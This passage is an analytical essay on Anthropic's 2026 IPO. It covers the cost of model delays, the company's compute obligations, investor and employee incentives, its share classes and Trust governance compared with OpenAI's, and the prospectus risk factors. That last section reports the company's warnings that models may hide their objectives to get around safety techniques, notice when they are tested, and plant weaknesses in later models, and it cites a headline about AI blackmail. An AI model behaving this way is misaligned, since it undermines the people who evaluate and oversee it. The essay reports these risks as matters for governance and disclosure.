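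The reports also counted different things. In CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), about 80 per cent of the total was money Anthropic would owe regardless of use or under contracts it could not cancel. Most of the rest was the SpaceX deal, which it could largely cancel with 90 days' notice. The first public prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), IBTimes UK warned against treating the resulting $807 billion as a fixed debt. The November figure is the best because it is the company's own, but it covers payments as late as 2045.

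### A three-month delay

Anthropic received $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion that public investors paid in its share sale, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest, according to Libnanews. With the $26 billion private placement and the $131.8 billion it already had, Anthropic has about $237 billion before fees. That is 3.4 times its commitments for the next year, but only about a quarter of its total commitments.

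Suppose Anthropic postpones its next flagship model for three months over a safety problem, and revenue for the quarter stays at $17 billion instead of growing another 47 per cent to about $25 billion. The delay would then cost about $8 billion in sales.

Anthropic would still owe its suppliers about $17.5 billion for the quarter, if its payments are spread evenly over the year. Its other cash costs come to roughly $4.5 billion, judging by its third-quarter expenses excluding computing, pay in shares and donated shares. It would spend about $5 billion more than it earned, which it could easily afford because that is 2 per cent of its reserve.

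This example probably overstates the cost because it attributes all of the company's growth to one model. Anthropic releases models often, and existing customers may find more uses for the ones they have. But the example also assumes that no customer leaves for good, and it leaves out sales lost in later quarters because growth restarts from a lower level.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so a lab may be able to survive a few months without the best model, at least while the whole market is growing this fast.

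Shareholders could lose much more than the company. If news of a delay cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by 10 per cent, investors would lose $150 billion on paper, nearly 19 times the lost sales. It would not take much to cause a fall of that size. The day after the listing, fears that insiders would sell pushed the shares down by as much as 10 per cent before the market opened, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

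### A two-year halt

If Anthropic stopped developing new models for two years but kept selling its existing ones, it would still owe $69.8 billion for computing in the first year. Tom's Hardware's estimate suggests the second year would cost $103 billion, bringing the total to about $173 billion. Other cash costs would add about $36 billion at the third-quarter rate. The amount left from the $237 billion would depend on how many customers stayed.

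| Revenue during the halt | Money left after two years |
|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $164 billion |
| Averages half that rate | $96 billion |
| None | $28 billion |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would not run out of money during the halt even if every customer left. But if it had half its present revenue after the halt, it would spend about $87 billion a year more than it earned, and its remaining $96 billion would last little more than a year. It would still have more than $700 billion of commitments, and its newest model would be two years old.

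The second-year figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It covers only five contracts, so the real bill could be higher. But it also includes about $37 billion for SpaceX's chips, and Anthropic can give notice on that contract early in 2027. The calculation leaves out tax, interest, and any money Anthropic could make by renting out its idle chips.

A halt to training would also free chips for paying customers. Serving them took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, while at least two-thirds went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply. If it stopped training, it could sell them more of its existing models, and revenue might rise until rivals' newer models drew those customers away. Delaying a release would not free chips in the same way, because the lab can keep using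 them to train the next model.

Slower growth, including growth slowed for safety reasons, could make borrowing more expensive for Anthropic just when it needed the money. Under a March 2026 agreement, it can pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom, the chip company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at a 15 per cent discount to the market price.

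### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia supply Anthropic's computing power, directly or through the chips they make, and all four have invested in the company. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud services, which brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

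Some of these companies would not lose if Anthropic slowed down. Amazon will collect at least $110 billion by April 2036 even if Anthropic leaves the capacity unused. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and distributes its models, so it benefits when Anthropic grows quickly, but it also develops competing models and might gain customers from a delay. Google and Microsoft are in a similar position. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

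Amazon has no vote and no seat on Anthropic's board, so it can't order the company to release a model. It could have more influence as a lender. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages, which Mint says depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes the credit as opening when Amazon delivers the capacity. In either case, Anthropic gets the money by expanding, so it might have to do without it if it slowed down.

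Broadcom has a more straightforward interest in Anthropic's growth. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom may have to cover up to about $43 billion of the lenders' losses. Broadcom therefore needs Anthropic to earn enough to pay its rent, regardless of why its earnings might fall short.

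Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The New Republic (2026) says that the top two are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, though Anthropic has not named them. If that is right, two of Anthropic's suppliers could respond to a delay by buying less Claude and using more of their own or another lab's models.

### Employees and founders

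Almost every Anthropic employee could lose a lot of money if the share price fell. About 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million, and about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, according to estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. They can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

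The plans protect outside investors from an employee who learns of a safety problem and sells before the public hears about it. But they also prevent her from avoiding the fall in price if she reports the problem. Suppose she has $10 million in shares and plans to sell 35 per cent after the first results. If a safety delay announced the week before cuts the price by 10 per cent, she loses $350,000 on that sale. She may well report the problem anyway, but bad news is especially expensive for staff in the weeks just before a planned sale.

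The founders have to wait longer, up to a year, to sell most of their shares, so they have less reason to worry about the price in any one week. According to the Khaleej Times, the seven founders' shares were together worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

Amodei has said that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, they will give away about $120 billion and keep about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each. The pledge makes personal greed a less convincing explanation for their decisions. But a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price, since a 10 per cent fall would leave those causes with $12 billion less. Founders could even persuade themselves that a risky release was justified by the good the money would do.

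Anthropic has a similar scheme for its staff. Employees it hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company gives three shares for each one they pledge. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches them one for one. The charities also benefit from a high share price.

### OpenAI's bills

OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations by November 2025, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). That is more than Anthropic's total, but the figure came from public announcements rather than a prospectus. Much of it was for Stargate, a data centre project whose costs OpenAI expected to share with partners. Because OpenAI's preliminary filing is confidential, outsiders can't yet compare its revenue and cash with its bills, as they can for Anthropic.

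OpenAI may list in 2027, but until it does, news of a delay can't cause a sudden fall in a public share price. That may have made it easier to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI still has to persuade private investors to fund its expansion, and a company preparing to sell shares wants its latest accounts to show strong growth. A long halt in the months before the listing could therefore be even more awkward than one afterwards.

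Neither lab can count on a government rescue if it halts for too long. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's senior AI official, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

### Does a reputation for safety pay for itself?

Anthropic's supporters can reply that a reputation for caution wins business customers, as Fortune has suggested, so a delay may earn back some of what it costs. If this effect is large, safety and revenue conflict less than the calculations above imply.

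Most of the evidence suggests that customers buy Claude because it works well, especially for programming. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's 25 per cent, and its share of coding at 42 per cent. It attributed the lead to particular model releases, though it also mentioned customers in industries with strict compliance rules, who may care more about safety. In May 2026, with revenue at an annual rate of more than $47 billion, Anthropic said that its coding tools had driven much of its growth, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic also tells investors that many businesses adopt Claude after employees try it and recommend it at work, which also suggests that the product's quality matters most.

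Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute made its principles famous, but its revenue growth is only weak evidence that this attracted customers. Revenue grew 132 per cent in the first quarter, most of which preceded the refusal, and 144 per cent in the second. Customers clearly didn't desert the company, but revenue was already growing very fast, and Anthropic was also improving its products and adding capacity at the time.

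Business customers also want a supplier that won't suddenly withdraw a product. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro (*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 2026) that Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models in the summer of 2026 and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. He said customers who had not planned for this had to scramble. The interruption did not come from Anthropic's own safety policy, but a customer whose software has stopped working may not care why. Delaying a new model would be much less disruptive than withdrawing one already in use.

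In its filing, Anthropic is not optimistic that safety measures will pay for themselves. It warns that they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic. This is a risk factor, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic's executives expect a loss. Still, better evidence that caution has commercial value would be customers who chose Claude over a more capable model because they trusted Anthropic more.

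The $8 billion of sales lost in the three-month example equals about 12 per cent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. To make up for it within a year, Anthropic would have to win or keep that much extra business because of the delay. A bank that had just seen a rival lab's agent damage its files might switch for that reason, but a customer with no such experience has less reason to.

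## Anthropic's share structure and OpenAI's foundation: who can put safety before profit

Anthropic can afford to delay a model for three months, but someone must have the power to order the delay. At most American companies, directors ultimately have that power, and shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened shareholders' control over their directors, in quite different ways.

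### What Delaware law asks of directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance several interests but gives none of them a fixed weight. A competent board would rarely lose a challenge to its decision, because a court will accept the decision as long as the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

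Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. So Amodei could vote on whether to release a model and still be considered disinterested, even though his shares were worth roughly $21 billion at the offer price.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer valuation, 2 per cent would be worth $30 billion, so the listing made it far easier to qualify. Both an investor who wants faster releases and a charity that wants slower ones can now meet the minimum. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't, because its single share has no market value.

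The law gives a board much the same protection whether or not it puts safety before sales. Suppose Anthropic's safety staff find a fault in a finished model, and fixing it would take three months and cost $8 billion in sales. If the directors hear the evidence and vote to wait, a shareholder who sues over the lost sales will almost certainly lose, because a sensible person could approve of waiting. If the directors hear the same evidence and release the model with extra monitoring, a shareholder who sues because they think this reckless will probably lose too, because a sensible person could also approve of that decision.

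When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that public benefit status doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to put the public's interests first. It therefore gave the Trust, an outside body, power over who sits on the board.

### Five classes of share

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share on general matters; 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
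| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes "Class T" directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. These shares have no votes, so Anthropic's management can't use the fund to influence shareholder elections.

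The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the total vote, however many Class A votes there are. Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic release models more often, and ten billion Class A shares vote in favour. If the founders vote only their Class F share against it, that share counts for about 10.04 billion votes and the proposal fails by about 40 million. If Anthropic then sells another five billion Class A shares and they all support the proposal too, the Class F share counts for about 15.06 billion votes and the proposal still fails. The founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, and voting those against the proposal would widen the margin.

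Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can usually direct it, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Those four can outvote the other three founders and all public shareholders combined. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. In the example above, the proposal would then pass. Public shareholders can therefore win a vote like this only if a majority of the founders agrees with them or the founders fail to reach a majority.

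This is less concentrated than Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, because Amodei needs the support of at least three colleagues. But the seven are hardly independent of one another, since they left OpenAI together and two of them are siblings.

The founders' control was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founders' share in the first. The Trust already had the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That might be true, but founders who simply wanted to stay in charge would probably say the same.

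Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Shares in technology companies that have listed with such structures since 1980 have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may be because the most promising companies can get investors to accept worse terms.

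The Class F share has no expiry date, but if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes it back without payment after a further 450 days. A founder can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and keep their say, so the pledge to donate 80 per cent won't end the arrangement.

### The seventh director

Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model. The board and the executives it supervises make that decision, so the choice of directors matters more than the 50.1 per cent.

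Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of the board. But according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the Trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have the majority of votes in those elections. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

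The two accounts are compatible if the seventh director counts as a Class T director. Four of the seven directors then belong to that class, but the Trust fully controls only three of the seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the founders can reject anyone they expect to vote against them.

The Trust's power over the board helped the founders get into this position. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's nominating committee to be independent of management. Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from that rule. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

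The Trust seems to have had a stronger position before the listing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the Trust would appoint one of five directors at first and three later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, but one of them, the technology executive Jay Kreps, left in May, as Kingston noted. By then the board had seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, reports that the Trust still hadn't replaced Kreps by early October. The Trust had therefore held its majority for only about a month before the listing made the fourth seat depend on the founders' consent.

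### When the Trust and the founders disagree

If the trustees think a finished model is too dangerous to release but the founders want to sell it, the trustees can't order the company to stop on their own. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but they can overrule it only through the directors.

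The Trust's three directors vote to stop the release and the founders' three vote to go ahead, so the seventh director decides. If she sides with the Trust, the board can tell Amodei to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refuses. Otherwise, the model goes on sale. The Trust can't remove her without the committee's consent, and replacing its three directors wouldn't help because they already agree with the trustees. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority".

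An empty seventh seat could be even worse for the Trust. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Amodei could settle a three-three split.

The Trust also has a direct power under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company justifies a release in a Risk Report largely by pointing to its rivals, the report needs the Trust's approval. If the trustees refused, Anthropic would break its own policy by going ahead on those grounds. But it could rewrite the policy or justify the release another way.

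If the founders want to hold the model back and the trustees want it released, perhaps because it would speed up medical research, Amodei can decline to release it. The Trust's three directors could overrule him only with the vote of the seventh director, whom the founders' committee had approved. Public shareholders couldn't outvote the founders, and a court would probably accept the delay as a reasonable balance of interests.

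The founders can therefore stop a release much more easily than the Trust can. This works well if the founders are more cautious than everyone else, as they say they are. If they become less cautious, perhaps because a rival is about to overtake them, the trustees will need the support of a director the founders had accepted.

The trustees could still put pressure on the founders in a disagreement over safety. If they replaced a director over it, or resigned together, customers, employees and regulators would want to know why. The threat of that might make the founders reconsider, but the trustees would have to be willing to damage the company.

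### How the Trust can be changed

In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and made it possible to change. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, along with either the board or the other shareholders. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained board seats.

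*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that this meant the public could not judge how secure the Trust was. If the required majority was low, a few large investors might have been able to end the Trust. Shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could also enforce its governing agreement. Such shareholders could have had more power over the Trust than the public it was meant to serve.

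The agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, according to loops. Anthropic's charter then allowed the Trust's special shares to become ordinary ones only with the Trust's consent, so any way to remove the Trust against its will had to be in that agreement. A separate voting agreement, also private, might have limited which directors the Trust could appoint.

The power to overrule the Trust now lies mainly inside the company. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and almost all of an employee's votes depend on how many ordinary shares she has pledged to charity. Early employees could pledge more of their shares than later recruits, so they probably have more influence.

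This makes the Trust safer from outside investors, who now need the founders' support to get rid of it. It also lets the people whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check unite against it. Employees might defend the Trust, since many of them joined Anthropic for its mission. But they would be voting on a dispute that could greatly affect the value of their shares and of their gifts to charity.

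The Trust would become stronger if the founders left, because the employees' Class E shares expire with the founders' share, while the Trust keeps its right to elect Class T directors. Public shareholders would then decide the other seats and general matters. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so these shareholders could not replace all their directors at once.

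But Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the "singularity" Anthropic anticipates, when AI starts improving faster than people can follow. If he is right, the Trust will be strongest only after the company has made the decisions that most needed an independent check.

Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the Trust's share. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in its charter. That would stop a new holder from formally turning Anthropic into an ordinary company just by appointing different directors. But those directors could give safety much less weight and still meet the legal duty to balance.

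### Who the trustees are

The Trust had four members and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve who won a Nobel Prize for research on the role of banks in financial crises, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

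None of the four trustees in October had built a career in AI safety research. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a later trustee with a background in law, had co-led a California working group on frontier models, according to Anthropic, but he was not among the four. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

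His criticism is partly unfair because the trustees choose directors and don't test models. People who have run large organisations may be good at spotting a director who won't stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke has also made urgent decisions when experts disagreed and delay could have been disastrous.

But the trustees would need technical judgement in the disputes that matter most. If Anthropic's researchers said a model was safe and an outside evaluator disagreed, the trustees would have to decide whether the disagreement was serious enough to replace a director. Without their own expert, they could end up relying on the company's staff. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, which would help, but the review might not finish before a launch.

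The Trust's independence also depends on who chooses its members. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees are supposed to elect their successors for one-year terms. This keeps shareholders out of the choice, but it could lead the trustees to choose people who think as they do.

The board's own safety and risk committee has a similar gap in expertise. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a heavily regulated industry decides whether a product is safe enough to sell, which is useful experience for an AI company. But unlike a drug company, which needs a regulator's approval before it sells a medicine, Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether its products are safe enough.

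Fan and Nguyen, two law professors writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Such a law would stop a company from abolishing an inconvenient committee, but it would do much less good if the committee could only advise the people who wanted to launch a product.

### OpenAI's board before and after 2025

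A board with complete legal control can still lose a dispute, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The non-profit's directors, who had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

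OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. A researcher who wrote a paper on such boards told Fortune (2026) that the attempt probably made OpenAI less safe, because the directors and researchers who cared most about safety later left. That is hard to prove, since some of them might have left anyway. But the episode probably made directors at other labs more reluctant to dismiss a popular chief executive.

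Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The trustees indeed can't dismiss Amodei themselves. But if the board dismissed him over a release, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's employees had then. They could also vote with the founders to overrule the Trust, whereas OpenAI's employees had no formal power to overrule their board.

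OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its right to appoint every company director. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions and order the company to halt a release.

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before the change went ahead, because its non-profit was a charity and they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI promised them that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The attorneys general also required the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and secured advance notice of major changes to OpenAI's governance.

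OpenAI's rule about safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary Delaware duty to balance. In the earlier example of a faulty model, Anthropic's directors could openly count $8 billion of lost sales as a reason to release it, while OpenAI's directors could not count them at all. But an OpenAI director who wanted the money could still defend the release as serving the mission, for example because revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

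Public officials can also hold OpenAI to its promises. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had a similar opportunity to set conditions for it. An attorney general doesn't need to own $2 million of shares or show that a decision lost money, but must learn about the problem and be willing to challenge one of the world's most valuable companies.

OpenAI's safety committee could order Altman to stop a release he wanted to go ahead with, which is a much more direct power than the Anthropic Trust has. But when OpenAI restructured, the same people filled most of the seats on the Foundation's board and the company's board, and Altman sat on both. Directors who had just approved a launch as members of the company's board might then be asked, as members of the Foundation's board, to support a committee trying to stop it. The academic who spoke to Fortune argues that the directors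 are no more constrained now than they were in 2023.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who are supposed to be disinterested, the Foundation also has a financial interest in its company. It owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI when the company completed its restructuring. A costly delay would therefore leave it with less money for its charitable work, though it may still choose safety.

### Protection from shareholders and from founders

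Anthropic is very well protected from outside shareholders. They can sell their shares and push the price down, but they can't elect a director against the founders' wishes and would find it very hard to force a sale of the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the founders' and the Trust's interests might differ from theirs.

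It protects much less well against the founders' own judgement. If the founders became too willing to take risks, the Trust would need to persuade the seventh director, keep the employees from siding with the founders, and act before the model went on sale.

On paper, OpenAI's rules offer more protection from its chief executive than Anthropic's do, because a committee can stop a release without controlling the company's board. They also reduce outside shareholders' influence by not letting them choose the directors. But OpenAI's people have so far been harder to control than its rules suggest. The board's legal powers made little difference in 2023, when investors and employees united behind Altman.

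Outsiders would learn more about either company from a public disagreement than from another revision of its charter. At OpenAI, for example, the committee could block a launch that Altman wanted and remain in office afterwards. At Anthropic, the Trust could nominate an independent-minded AI safety specialist as the seventh director, and the founders would have to decide whether to accept her.

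## Anthropic's prospectus: what investors are told about safety

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sue the company if its prospectus misled them. The prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, therefore shows how Anthropic describes its own safety when a false statement could cost it billions of dollars.

Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 when it listed in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Very few companies going public warn that their product might end humanity, although Jay Ritter, a University of Florida expert on share offerings, told CBS News that they commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

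### What Anthropic warns about

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company acknowledges people "within our organization" share the concern. Amodei has been much blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats making models behave as intended as a routine problem.

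The more specific warnings are about Anthropic losing the ability to check its own work. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved during this work could damage Anthropic's systems or plant weaknesses in later models. CBS News quotes the company's warning that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It warns that AI research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

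These warnings, and Anthropic's admission that models may notice when it is testing them, give investors a reason to trust good safety results less as the models improve. Some abilities may also go unnoticed until customers are using a model, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, shareholders would lose no more than in an ordinary bankruptcy, because they can't lose more than they paid for their shares. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so most of the cost would fall on the victims or on taxpayers.

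Anthropic also warns investors that its models might "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status", which could bring new rules on how it treats them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. It says customers might sue over harm done by an AI agent that they set up and supervised themselves, and that an accident at another lab could hurt Anthropic by turning the public and governments against the whole industry.

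Anthropic lists its own public statements about the dangers of AI as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that the company also fears its positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff.

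The filing gives no figure for safety spending. It also has little on how AI affects the people who use it at work. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

### How Anthropic describes the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic tells investors that President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models and that the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also says the dispute could damage its reputation whoever wins in court.

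Anthropic gets less than 1 per cent of its revenue from government contracts, so it is mainly worried about losing other business. It warned that the government's opinion of it could drive away commercial customers and partners, as well as threaten government contracts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* contrasts this with SpaceX, which warned investors that it could lose government contracts if its relationship with US agencies worsened. Anthropic also gave the example of the June export restrictions, which had led it to switch off two models for every customer.

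"May experience" is cautious wording for a company that had claimed in September that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage when seeking the courts' help and to play it down when seeking investors' money. Both statements could be honest, since lost sales can't be counted and the company's revenue grew throughout. But an investor who read only the sentence in the prospectus would think the losses had not yet happened.

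### Two sentences about safety

The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules require or that readers need in order not to be misled. Investors who bought the shares in the offering do not have to prove that anyone lied. The directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe what it said.

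If Anthropic had written "We are committed to safety" in its prospectus, American courts would call the sentence puffery, meaning that it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. An investor who sued after the company skipped an important test would probably lose, because the sentence doesn't promise any particular test. The investor would have a better chance with a memo showing that the directors were planning to close the safety team when they signed the prospectus. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a stated opinion if the speaker did not hold it or misled them by leaving out facts.

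The sentence "We did not deploy before safeguards were in place" is much riskier. If a model went on sale on 1 March but its filter for questions about biological weapons did not work until 8 March, the sentence would be false, and it would not matter that the executives believed it. Investors would still have to show that the gap was material. They might fail if nobody had exploited it, but they would have a strong case if someone had used the model that week to get help with a weapon.

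If the news then pushed the shares 20 per cent below the offer price, an investor who had bought $10,000 of them could claim up to $2,000. The company could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Public investors paid $81.3 billion in Anthropic's offering, so their claims could reach about $16 billion, twice the estimated $8 billion of sales lost in a three-month delay. On those figures, delaying the model would cost less than releasing it early and making a false statement about it. But companies usually settle such cases for a small fraction of the investors' losses, so the law deters them less than this example suggests.

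A company can also make its statements about safeguards easier to defend by choosing what counts as a safeguard. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 standard by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had written only part of that definition when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The policy then in force set out which abilities would call for ASL-4, but not the detailed early-warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. A company's claim that it followed its policy can therefore be true under one version and false under another, so the claim is of little use to investors unless the company names the version.

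The law punishes false factual claims far more readily than empty ones, so a careful lawyer will prefer the empty ones. Much of the language in Anthropic's prospectus is empty in this way. The company believes that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment", and it says of its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Its disclosure that it paused training of a flagship model for more than a month is far more useful, because it is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

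### Why lawyers like long warnings

The law treats promises about the future, such as "We will not deploy before safeguards are in place", differently. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts if they included meaningful warnings or did not know the forecast was false, but it excluded initial public offerings. A company listing for the first time has to rely on an older doctrine developed by judges. Under that doctrine, specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading, so the company has a strong reason to warn about every risk.

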